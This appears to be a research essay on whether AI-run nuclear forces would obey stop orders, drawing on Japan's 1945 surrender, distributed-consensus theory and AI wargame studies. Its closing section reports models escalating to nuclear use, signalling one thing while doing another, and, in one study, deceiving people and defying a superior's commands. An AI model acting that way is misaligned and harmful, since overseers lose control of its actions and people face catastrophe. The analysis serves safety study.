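When Iran's leaders wanted a ceasefire in 2026, their government was damaged and their new supreme leader's hold over his commanders was uncertain. Japan still had a working government in August 1945, and *The Japanese Decision to Surrender* (Cox, 2020) notes that the Japanese believed their emperor, Hirohito, to be divine. Even so, it took days to stop Japan's forces, and some officers in Tokyo tried to keep the news of surrender from going out.

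The government was split. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bomb and the Soviet attack on Manchuria, the six men who directed the war agreed that they must preserve the throne but disagreed on other terms. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation. The prime minister asked Hirohito to choose, and Hirohito sided with the foreign minister, who wanted only the guarantee for the throne. He had to step in again on 14 August, after the American reply. Cox calls him the ultimate decision maker, but according to a more exact history from the U.S. Naval Institute (1955), he had great influence and no legal power to decide, so his opinion became policy only when the cabinet endorsed it.

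In *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, the historian Richard Frank points out that a legitimate authority had to decide on Japan's surrender, and then the armed forces had to comply. American planners had worried about compliance since April. No Japanese unit had surrendered in the Pacific War, and if the forces ignored their government, the Allies would have to defeat four to five million men piecemeal. Frank draws on Japan's official war history and American intercepts of Japanese messages.

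### The coup in Tokyo

Hirohito recorded a speech announcing the surrender, for broadcast at noon on 15 August. The night before, officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka tried to stop the broadcast. They killed the commander of the Imperial Guards, who had refused to join them, and put his seal on forged orders that sent his troops to occupy the palace. They searched for the recording but did not find it. The coup collapsed because War Minister Anami and the chiefs of staff would not support it, and Anami killed himself.

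The rebels knew that Hirohito had decided to surrender. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they believed that traitors around the throne had misled him, and that officers could therefore disobey him for a while out of loyalty to his ancestors and to the throne as an institution.

Other extremists had already used forgery. On 11 August, newspapers printed a government statement meant to hint at peace beside a proclamation in Anami's name telling the army to fight to the bitter end. The proclamation later proved to be a fake, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Many readers concluded that the government wanted a last stand on the beaches.

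### Reaching Tokyo, and reaching the front

The two sides had not been in radio contact since 1942. According to Military Review's *Surrender on the Air*, an official history by the US Army's Signal Corps, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Manila began calling Tokyo at about 11 a.m. on 15 August. Tokyo's stations were busy with Geneva, Singapore and Stockholm and did not answer. The Americans tried other frequencies, other stations around the world and a battleship in Manila Bay. Tokyo did not acknowledge MacArthur's instruction to cease fire until 11.32 p.m., more than nine hours after his staff had handed it in for transmission. During the exchange, one Japanese operator began sending enciphered messages to Manila, apparently believing he was talking to a Japanese station.

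To guard against impostors, MacArthur told the Tokyo station to report any unauthorised transmission on its frequency and required Japan's envoy to bring a document authenticated by the emperor.

Hirohito's speech did not order the forces to stop. He gave that order at 4 p.m. on 16 August, 28 hours after the broadcast. Around noon that day, Japanese aircraft had attacked Allied ships off the island of Shikoku. Tokyo reported the attack to MacArthur, explained that the pilots had not yet received an order to stop, and asked him to keep Allied forces away from the coast.

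Tokyo also warned him how long the order would take to have full effect. It estimated 48 hours in Japan, six days in China, Manchuria, Korea and most of the southern regions, and eight on Bougainville. For New Guinea and the Philippines it allowed 12 days and said it could not foresee when, or whether, front-line troops would receive the order. Allied bombing had probably made the order harder to deliver. A British despatch in The Gazette records that officers waiting in Manila for Japan's envoys blamed the delay partly on political confusion and partly on bomb damage to communications.

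### Commanders who said they would fight on

Frank regards the overseas commanders as a greater threat to the surrender than the coup. General Torashiro Kawabe, the army's vice chief of staff, wrote in his diary that he shared a colleague's doubt that the commanders would obey. American codebreakers then intercepted messages in which the senior commanders in China and the southern region said they would not comply.

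Tokyo responded by sending members of the imperial family to headquarters in Manchuria, China and the south as Hirohito's personal representatives. According to the itinerary in Military Review, two parties would leave on 17 August and the third a day later, stopping overnight in Shanghai on its way to Saigon. Tokyo had to ask the Allies not to shoot down their planes.

On the same day Hirohito addressed the forces separately. World War II Database's *Imperial Rescript for the Surrender of Japanese Military* (1945) gives the Soviet entry into the war as a reason for stopping. Frank thinks Hirohito chose that reason to suit his audience. Commanders overseas knew little about atomic bombs and seem to have had little idea how far morale had fallen at home, but they understood the danger of a Soviet army.

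By 20 August, General Okamura, who commanded in China, had accepted arrangements for a formal surrender, according to the wartime press report *Capitulation in China*. The argument lasted longer in the south. *Going to Fight On*, a news agency report from Rangoon, said General Itagaki in Singapore was still vowing to defy the order in late August, arguing that the Japanese armies were undefeated. His superior, Field Marshal Terauchi, reportedly replied that more fighting would disgrace the army and end any hope of keeping a nucleus of it.

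It is hard to say what changed the commanders' minds, because the princes, Hirohito's message and the Soviet advance all came within about a week, and Frank infers the commanders' motives largely from their situation. Terauchi reportedly made a different argument, appealing to the army's own future. The government was not confident that its troops would obey. When a plane bringing Japanese delegates back from Manila had to ditch, the prime minister feared that Japanese troops had shot it down, according to the National WWII Museum.

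Some soldiers fought on for decades. Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda stayed in the jungle on the Philippine island of Lubang until March 1974. He had seen leaflets announcing the surrender but decided they were an enemy trick. He gave up only when his wartime commander, by then a bookseller, flew out and relieved him of duty.

### What a working recall needs

A recall is an authenticated order to stop or cancel an action already authorised. For it to work, four things have to happen:

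- The order arrives.
- The recipient believes it is genuine.
- The recipient accepts that the sender is entitled to give it.
- The recipient obeys.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Troops deep in New Guinea might never have heard from Tokyo. Onoda received the news but thought it was false. Hatanaka knew it was true but thought advisers had corrupted the emperor's decision. Itagaki seems to have questioned only whether he should obey.

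Engineers could make forgery much harder with digital signatures, which let a regional system check that a message came from someone holding the right key. The leaflets dropped for Onoda had no comparable check. But a signature proves only that someone used the key. That person may have stolen it, as the rebels in Tokyo stole a general's seal after killing him.

It is harder to verify that the sender is entitled to give the order, because that depends on political facts that a signature can't show. Besides a line of succession, a regional system would need a rule about coercion, since a captured president might sign a stop order at gunpoint. A system told to serve the nation's lasting interests, and allowed to judge whether its leader was acting under pressure, could reach Hatanaka's conclusion by similar reasoning. A system that obeyed any correctly signed message would avoid this problem,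 but anyone who captured the key could disarm it.

The Allies left Hirohito in place in 1945 and used his authority to stop Japanese forces, which avoided the question of who was entitled to give the order. Truman's *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers* contains the text of their ceasefire order. Japan's own headquarters issued it "by direction of the Emperor", so a Japanese officer who would have ignored MacArthur could obey it.

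Sending a person might also stop an AI-run force, if that person carried a physical key or could switch the system off. But the princes needed a day or two even with airfields, fuel and an enemy willing to let them through, all of which a messenger might lack after a nuclear attack.

### Making peace after a nuclear attack

Cold War strategists knew that ending a nuclear war would be difficult. *Every War Must End*, by the American strategist Fred Iklé, examines why governments keep fighting when it no longer helps them. According to Kirkus Reviews (1971), the book argues that leaders lose their grip on reality when they must choose between surrender and destruction, and that hawks and doves cannot agree on the national interest. Japan's cabinet had both problems. But these problems arise within a government that still exists, and decapitation may leave no leaders to debate surrender.

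In *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981), the Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued that command networks were more vulnerable than the weapons they controlled, so leaders would probably lose control of a nuclear war early. Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US secretary of defence, noted that a prolonged nuclear war would require coherent command for weeks or months after a major attack. The Pentagon nevertheless said it needed the means to "impose termination" of such a war on favourable terms.

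A paralysed command cannot surrender, or at least cannot make its remaining forces do so. This is a problem for a Cold War argument for striking first, described by Davis (2020), in which the attacker might paralyse the enemy's command, destroy most of its weapons and perhaps force it to surrender. The Americans came closer to creating this problem in 1945 than they may have realised. On 9 August Anami told the cabinet that the next atomic bomb might fall on Tokyo. If one had killed Hirohito, the Allies would have lost the one man whose order the overseas armies eventually obeyed. Kawabe had already drafted a plan that day to continue the war, possibly with the army's headquarters ruling the country.

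Paul Bracken's 1983 book described a central command that restrains its own forces. Bracken (2024) complains that armed forces expect to attack enemy communications and make detailed plans to do so, but ignore the effect on escalation. These attacks would also cut the links needed to send a stop order.

Governments have been reluctant to plan for ending a nuclear war, partly because they fear that such planning would weaken deterrence. The political scientist Cimbala describes this resistance and thinks planners must overcome it. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) quotes an American Cold War document which said that negotiations after a "nation-killing attack" would have little chance of success, and that attempting them must not weaken the ability to destroy the Soviet Union. A state that automated its arsenal to deter attack would have the same reason to leave out the stop order.

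The risk of forgery is another reason an AI-run nuclear force might reject a genuine order to stop. An enemy that could fake a stop order would disarm its opponent with a radio message, which is far easier than destroying the missiles. Builders would therefore want strict checks, but strict checks also reject more genuine orders, especially when the war has destroyed some of the equipment that confirms them or killed the officials who hold the keys.

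### Ten systems and one stop order

Suppose a state has ten regional systems, and each independently receives and accepts a genuine stop order with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten stop is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. On average, one would keep fighting. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten stop, each would need to stop with a probability of about 0.99.

The 0.9 figure is invented but not especially pessimistic. If each of the four conditions for a recall held 97.4 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold with a probability of 0.9.

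How much it helps to repeat the order depends on why a system failed to stop. If radio faults caused all the failures, and each attempt had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting through, three attempts would give each system a 99.9 per cent chance of receiving the order and raise the chance of stopping all ten to about 99 per cent. If a system had rejected the order as a forgery, it would probably reject the copies too. The sender might not know which had happened. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee agreement.

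If the ten systems were copies of one AI model and always accepted or rejected an order together, all ten would stop 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for independent systems. In the other 10 per cent of cases the entire arsenal would fight on, which would happen with independent systems in only about one in ten billion cases.

A single system that continues attacking can restart the war, because an enemy that has agreed to a ceasefire and is then hit by another warhead has no reliable way to tell a fault from a deception. It may decide that the peace offer was a trick to gain time, and strike regions whose systems had stopped. As with regional copies of Perimeter, the new explosions could set those systems off again, and the enemy's continued attacks would also be evidence that the stop order had been forged. If the enemy also had ten such systems, the chance that all twenty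 stopped would be about 12 per cent.

Japan's ceasefire survived the attack off Shikoku partly because the Japanese government had already told MacArthur that some units would be slow to stop, and could explain the attack the next day. The damage was also small enough for him to accept the explanation. A government that had lost its capital might be unable to send either message, and its enemy might not accept an explanation if the attack had destroyed a city.

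## What computers cut off from each other can agree on

No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee agreement. The proof is usually told as a story about two generals. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the computer scientist Jim Gray with introducing the story in 1978. Two divisions of an army sit on hilltops above an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

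General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He cannot tell whether it has arrived, so he will not attack until B confirms it. B sends a confirmation but cannot tell whether it has arrived, and he knows A will not attack without it. He therefore needs A to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

The proof works by induction on the number of messages that get through. If none do, B has not heard of the plan, so there can be no joint attack. Suppose that *k* messages are never enough but that *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The scheme guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. Both would then attack after only *k* messages, which contradicts the assumption. So no number of messages is enough, even if every message arrives.

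The proof rules out certainty but allows a high probability of agreement. If A decides to attack regardless and sends ten messengers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of arriving, B will fail to hear from A about once in ten billion tries. A then runs a small risk of attacking alone, which the original problem forbids.

Enemies trying to arrange a ceasefire over a damaged link are deadlocked if neither side will stop firing until it is sure that the other will. One side can break the deadlock only by stopping first and risking that the other keeps firing. A government ordering its own forces to stop doesn't face this problem, because each regional system can stop when it receives the order, whatever the others do.

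### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' difficulty with the idea of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If *Eφ* means "everyone in the group knows *φ*", then *φ* is common knowledge when *Eφ*, *EEφ*, *EEEφ* and every longer version are all true.

If a scheme guarantees that two generals, A and B, attack together, they must provably have common knowledge of the attack. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows A's plan, and after the reply, A knows that B knows it. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, but the generals can exchange only finitely many messages. *Common knowledge revisited* summarises the general result that, where delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that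 would not have been so without them.

Halpern and Moses also use a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can each see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. If two or more are muddy, every child already knew this, yet the announcement eventually lets the muddy ones work out that they are muddy. Telling each child secretly would not have helped, because no child would have known that the others had been told. A broadcast that every regional system is certain to receive would likewise do more than the same message sent to each one separately, but a war is likely to remove that certainty.

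Many tasks don't require full common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms that let a group coordinate eventually or within a fixed time, and computers can often achieve these if messages get through in the end. For example, Japan's surrender in 1945 required its forces to stop fighting within days, but not all at the same moment.

### Generals who lie

In Gray's story the generals are honest, but their messenger may not arrive. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) covers a case in which every message arrives, but some senders are faulty and may send conflicting messages to different recipients. An American missile defence command paid for part of the work.

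In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. This is impossible to guarantee with three generals, one of them a traitor, and unsigned messages. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He must attack in case Lieutenant 2 is lying, because the commander would then be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore order one to attack and the other to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants will obey different orders.

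In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* faulty ones. This follows from the fact that three members cannot cope with one faulty member. If 3*f* members could cope with *f* faulty ones, then three members could cope with one by each simulating a separate group of *f*, because the faulty member would control only *f* of the simulated members.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement among the loyal ones even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of his own order and the two reported to him. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is the traitor, the two honest lieutenants outvote him. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same answer. A lieutenant who receives no order,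 or finds no majority, retreats by default. The proof would work just as well if the default were to attack, as long as everyone used the same one.

Rough agreement is no easier to reach than exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, because a commander could use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat".

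With unforgeable signatures, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because a lieutenant can no longer invent an order from his commander. But the scheme still assumes that messages arrive and that a general can tell when one is missing, an assumption that fails when a link has broken. Signatures also don't guard against mistakes, since a regional system with a flawed sensor could correctly sign a false report.

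### The choice during a partition

A partition is a break in communication that splits a network into parts that still work but cannot reach each other. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a service on such a network cannot be both consistent and available. A service is consistent if its responses are the ones a single central server would have given, and available if every request eventually gets a response. Gilbert and Lynch give these definitions and a short proof in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. Engineers had run into the trade-off long before 2000, and *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) traces it to the 1970s.

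In the proof, a break separates server 1 from server 2. Somebody stores a value on server 1, and somebody else then asks server 2 what the value is. Nothing from server 1 can reach server 2, so however long server 2 waits, its state is the same whichever value server 1 holds. It can give an answer that may be wrong, or it can never answer. A regional system that has lost contact with the capital is in the same position, and the value it lacks is "fight on" or "ceasefire".

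A long delay in messages can cause the same problem as a broken connection. Gilbert and Lynch describe a 1985 proof that no method can guarantee agreement among the remaining machines if messages may take any length of time and a single machine may crash. The others cannot distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one, however long they wait. The same difficulty arose in Omaha in 1961.

The choice between consistency and availability resembles the always/never dilemma. A force that waits for agreement may fail to carry out a proper order, while one that doesn't wait may act wrongly. But consistency requires only agreement, so five commands that all launched on the same false warning would be consistent and would still have broken the "never" rule. Availability is also a weaker demand than "always", because it requires only an eventual response, whereas a retaliatory force has to act before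 an enemy destroys it.

A database has to choose between consistency and availability only during a partition, but "always" and "never" conflict even when every link works. And unlike a commander who launches by mistake, a database can often correct a wrong answer later.

Gilbert and Lynch note that engineers often divide a system into parts, or into kinds of operation, and settle the trade-off separately for each. An arsenal built this way might let any region cease fire on its own but require agreement before any region fired.

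### GitHub's 43 seconds

In a split brain, two parts of a partitioned system each act as the sole authority. GitHub, which stores software code for programmers, had a closely related failure in October 2018 after a very short network break. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) gives the sequence minute by minute.

At 22:52 Universal Time, technicians replacing faulty optical equipment cut the link between GitHub's main data centre on the American East Coast and its network hub there for 43 seconds. Each of the company's databases had one primary copy, which accepted changes and passed them on to the other copies. A program called Orchestrator managed the copies and could replace a failed primary with another copy. It ran in the main data centre, in a public cloud on the East Coast and in a second data centre on the West Coast. The instances of the program used a method called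 Raft to choose a leader by majority.

When the link broke, the parts of Orchestrator in the cloud and on the West Coast could still reach each other. They formed a quorum, the minimum number of members that must agree before a group may act, and began appointing new primaries on the West Coast. Once the link came back, GitHub's applications started sending all their changes there. But the old primaries on the East Coast still held several seconds of changes they had never passed on. Each coast now had records that the other lacked, so the engineers could not simply go back to the old primaries.

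Alarms went off within two minutes. By the time the engineers understood that the problem affected many databases, the West Coast databases had been accepting changes for nearly 40 minutes. The engineers decided to protect users' data even if the site worked badly for longer, so they paused some services and restored databases from backups, which took hours. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break that caused it. One of the busiest databases had only 954 unshared changes. Staff were still reconciling records by hand when GitHub published its account nine days later.

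Orchestrator worked as configured. So did the vote, since only one side of the break had a majority and could choose a leader. The records diverged because the East Coast accepted changes before the West Coast had copies of them. A majority can appoint a new leader, but it cannot undo what the old one did and may have no record of it. If a capital sent one region an order just before the links broke, a successor elsewhere could take charge with full authority and no record of the order.

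Waiting a minute would have prevented the trouble, because the link would have been back by then. But in a real disaster, Orchestrator's waiting would have meant more time without a working primary. GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions, because GitHub's applications could not handle the delay of sending every change across the country.

### Votes among launch centres

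The American Minuteman missile force uses a quorum of people. Several underground launch control centres share the same missiles, and no centre can normally launch them alone. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force press office article, that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. The second vote can come from another centre or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

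Wiese reports that several centres can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch, so a single crew can neither start a launch nor prevent one. The Air Force calls its two aims nuclear surety and positive control, which correspond closely to "never" and "always".

The crews vote only on carrying out an order that the president has already given, not on whether to go to war. If regional AI systems had to vote on whether an enemy had destroyed the capital, they would be judging what had happened, and they could all be wrong.

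The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile National Historic Site* records 15 launch control centres for 150 missiles in South Dakota, or five for every 50. The table below assumes five centres, each with an invented 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly voting to act. The last two columns assume that all five are working.

| Votes needed | Chance that enough centres survive | Chance of false action, independent errors | Chance of false action, fully shared errors |
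|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Two | 81% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Three | 50% | 0.001% | 1% |

Five centres can survive or be destroyed in 32 equally likely combinations. One of these leaves no centre intact and five leave only one, so at least two survive in 26 of the 32. The five centres form ten pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong together, so the chance that at least one pair is wrong together is about 0.1 per cent.

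If the centres make their mistakes independently, requiring two votes instead of one makes false action about 50 times less likely and lowers the chance of being able to act by 16 percentage points, which is a worthwhile trade. If they always make the same mistakes, the second vote lowers the chance of being able to act by just as much but does not reduce false action. Even a small proportion of shared errors greatly raises the false-action rate. If a tenth of each centre's errors are shared by all five and the rest are independent, requiring three votes leaves a false-action rate of about 0.1 per cent, a hundred times the rate for fully independent errors. Experiments are needed to measure how often real AI models share their mistakes.

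A quorum of two among five also allows split brain. If a partition separates three centres from the other two, both sides have enough votes to act, and they may do opposite things. Requiring three votes prevents this, because any two groups of three drawn from five centres share at least one member, and that member can refuse to support two contradictory decisions. In general, quorums of *q* members out of *n* always overlap if 2*q* is greater than *n*.

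Majority rule can leave the survivors of an attack unable to agree. Gilbert and Lynch note that even on a network that eventually becomes stable, servers can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than half of them crash. If an enemy destroys three of five centres, the surviving two can never form a majority. They cannot safely remove the other three from the group and continue as a group of two, because they cannot tell whether those centres are destroyed or only cut off. The other three might still be working and removing them in turn.

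### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, crews at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force, for nearly 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports the Air Force's early explanation that one launch control centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot, and that the crews received information they could not verify. Security forces then spent several hours inspecting all 50 launch sites in person, and the Air Force found no sign of sabotage.

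Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board. Pessin (2010) adds in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s.

The quorum table assumes that a failed centre only loses its vote, but the centre at Warren kept transmitting. Because the centres took turns on a shared network, its fault seems to have disrupted all of them and cut the crews off from an entire squadron of 50 missiles. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, said that in 300 shifts he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At that rate, 50 missiles would practically never drop out together by coincidence. An officer in Wiese's article says that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system", which may be true of the ability to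 launch but apparently was not true of the crews' contact with the missiles.

According to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, the Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, because an airborne control centre could have taken over. But Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes that the centre at Warren could no longer detect and cancel unauthorised launch attempts. If both statements are right, the backup that morning was better at ensuring that an ordered launch could happen than at preventing an unauthorised one. Nobody tried to launch anything, so the gap did no harm.

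### Leases and numbered terms

A lease is authority that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it. Engineers use leases so that an old leader loses its authority even if no message can reach it.

Suppose GitHub's East Coast primaries had held a 60-second lease, which a majority of Orchestrator's parts renewed every ten seconds. When the link broke, the lease would have had 50 to 60 seconds left. The West Coast could not have taken over until the lease expired, at which point the East Coast would have stopped accepting changes. The link came back after 43 seconds, so the East Coast would have renewed its lease and the primaries would have stayed where they were.

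Leases depend on clocks, so if the clocks on the two coasts might differ by two seconds, the West Coast computer would have to wait two seconds longer to be safe. A computer can also check that its lease is valid, freeze for a few seconds, and then finish what it was doing after the lease has expired.

Numbering the leaders' terms guards against such late commands. Each new leader gets a higher number than the last and attaches it to every command. The machines that carry out the commands store the highest number they have received and reject any command with a lower one. If the leader for term 7 freezes and a majority then chooses a leader for term 8, any machine that has received a command from the new leader will reject the old one's commands. Raft numbers its leaders this way.

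A machine that is cut off with the old leader has received nothing from term 8, so it will keep obeying the leader from term 7. Numbering therefore works best alongside leases, which would end the old leader's authority over that machine as well. A majority has to approve each new number, or two isolated groups could both appoint a leader for term 8. Commands also need signatures, because otherwise an impostor could lock out every genuine leader by sending a command numbered one million.

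If a government used numbered terms, they would remove the danger of "multiple presidents" that Feaver and Geers describe, but only for forces that had heard from the latest president. Numbered terms would also let a region that holds the newer version of a standing order reject a delayed copy of the old one.

A time limit can discard things that people still want. While GitHub was clearing its backlog, its software dropped about 200,000 messages meant for other services because they were older than an internal time limit allowed. The engineers then lengthened the limit. A state that automated its arsenal to guarantee retaliation would have a similar reason to make any lease on launch authority long, since a short lease might expire soon after an enemy killed the people who could renew it.

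### Identical copies with the same plan

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that Gray's generals start without any plan for an attack. If they had agreed in camp to attack at dawn on Friday, they could have attacked together without a messenger. Copies of one AI model would start with much more in common. They could share instructions and a way of reasoning from them, and each could know that the others had both. Halpern and Moses treat information that engineers put into processors before the processors join a system as one source of common knowledge.

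Separated copies could therefore coordinate on anything settled beforehand. For example, they could all cease fire at a fixed time if their clocks were in sync. But they may be unable to coordinate their responses to later events, because each copy can act only on what it started with and what it has observed since the separation.

Suppose every copy follows the same rule, which is to launch if it observes an attack and hold fire if it does not. If the northern copy observes an attack and the southern copy does not, one launches and the other holds fire, although both have followed the rule. The same thing can happen with any rule that gives different answers to different observations, if two regions can observe different things. To guarantee that the copies agree, a rule must ignore everything they have observed since the links broke. An order to hold fire until contact returned would meet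 this condition, and so would an unconditional order to launch.

Identical copies following the same rules could often have different information about the war. If a nuclear explosion occurs and each of five copies has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that all five detect it or all five miss it is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59 per cent. In the other 41 per cent of cases, some copies would detect the explosion and others would miss it.

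The copies gain only a little by reasoning about one another. The northern copy can work out exactly what the southern one would do if it had detected an explosion, but not whether it detected one. The northern copy could choose the rule that gives the best average result over everything the other copies might have observed, though the builders could have calculated that rule in advance. The Byzantine generals also need more than a common method. Lamport and colleagues have them all combine their reports in the same way, and most of the algorithm is there to ensure that they all have the same reports.

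Two computers that observe the same things may still act differently. Halpern and Moses limit their analysis to deterministic systems, which always do the same thing after the same history. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same report could reach different conclusions unless their builders had given them the same random numbers.

Builders who wanted the copies to coordinate without messages would therefore make their software, instructions and even sensors as alike as possible. But the more alike the copies were, the less a vote among them would protect against a false launch.

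## How AI agents behave in simulated military command

Researchers can get some idea of what a regional AI system would do by putting existing models in charge of simulated forces. Most of these experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model acts as an agent when software carries out the actions it chooses, such as ordering a strike in a game, and returns the results to it. Nearly all the experiments cast the agent as a head of state or an adviser to one, so they are better evidence of how models use authority than of what they do when the person holding it disappears.

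### From the first wargames to Payne's nuclear crises

In 2023, the US military reportedly began testing five language models in a simulated conflict (Stanford HAI, 2024). An early academic study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had models run invented nations over 14 time steps. Every model escalated at some point, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and the models used nuclear weapons in rare cases. The models in that study are now several generations old.

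*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression.

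The models escalated readily. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of a strategic strike in 76 per cent. The first figure may be too high, because it seems to count every action above the threshold for tactical use, and some of those are threats in which nobody fires anything. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming something up to three rungs worse. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a wider tactical campaign in the other. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that it chose all-out war itself, but his main text gives the original choices.)

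In the simulation, only the side that had an accident was told that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 described its tactical campaign as "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that an accident turned it into a full nuclear exchange, and its opponent had no way to know that the escalation was accidental. A real enemy would have the same difficulty recognizing that a regional system had launched by mistake.

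Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. When the scenario set a time limit, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Payne acknowledges that he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect, with war more likely when the game had a known end. Its game was much simpler, and agents from four models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing.

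A regional system could face a deadline if an enemy was about to destroy its missiles or if its own power supply was failing. A lease on launch authority would also create a deadline, and a system that behaved as GPT-5.2 did in these games might launch just before the lease expired.

Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI systems could end a war among themselves, but the rules explain part of it, since a model lost ground if it chose a milder action than its opponent and lost the game if it surrendered. Nobody with authority over the models ordered them to stop, so the games do not show whether they would have obeyed.

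Nuclear threats rarely worked either. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response. The case for automatic retaliation assumes that a credible threat will make an attacker back down. These games are weak evidence against that assumption for human attackers, who have more to fear, but stronger evidence if AI systems advise both sides.

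### Lower rates in single decisions

In a much larger sample, models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 written scenarios. The scenarios varied in which country the model was advising and, for those about escalation, whether the text stressed a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

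A rate of 1.9 per cent is still high for a system that makes many decisions. If each of 40 turns independently carried that chance, the chance of nuclear use at some point would be about 54 per cent. A game also lets each side respond to the other's escalation, which a single question does not. A regional system fighting on alone would make a long series of decisions against an enemy who reacted to them, so Payne's format is closer to that situation, though Jensen and colleagues have much more reliable estimates.

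### Acting against orders

A system's caution or aggression does not establish whether it will keep to its limits. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested obedience more directly, running 14,400 simulations across 12 models. They built situations in which an agent's aims of being helpful, harmless and honest conflicted, on the theory that an agent intent on completing its task may accept a catastrophe to do so. Some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being deliberately prompted to. Some also violated instructions and a superior's commands.

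These results show that such disobedience can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in service, because the researchers designed the situations to bring it out. Models with stronger reasoning also often carried more risk. This is more worrying for an arsenal, because a state would presumably want the most capable model it could get and could not count on that capability to make the system safer.

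Xu and colleagues came closest to the case of a silent commander in a smaller test of one model, GPT-4o, in which the superior either refused permission or gave no answer. A refusal is an instruction, while silence leaves an agent with whatever default its builders or training gave it, so a model could obey a refusal and still act when it gets no answer. A test of one model from 2024 cannot settle how agents in general treat silence, and an unanswered request is a much weaker sign that command is gone than the loss of a government is.

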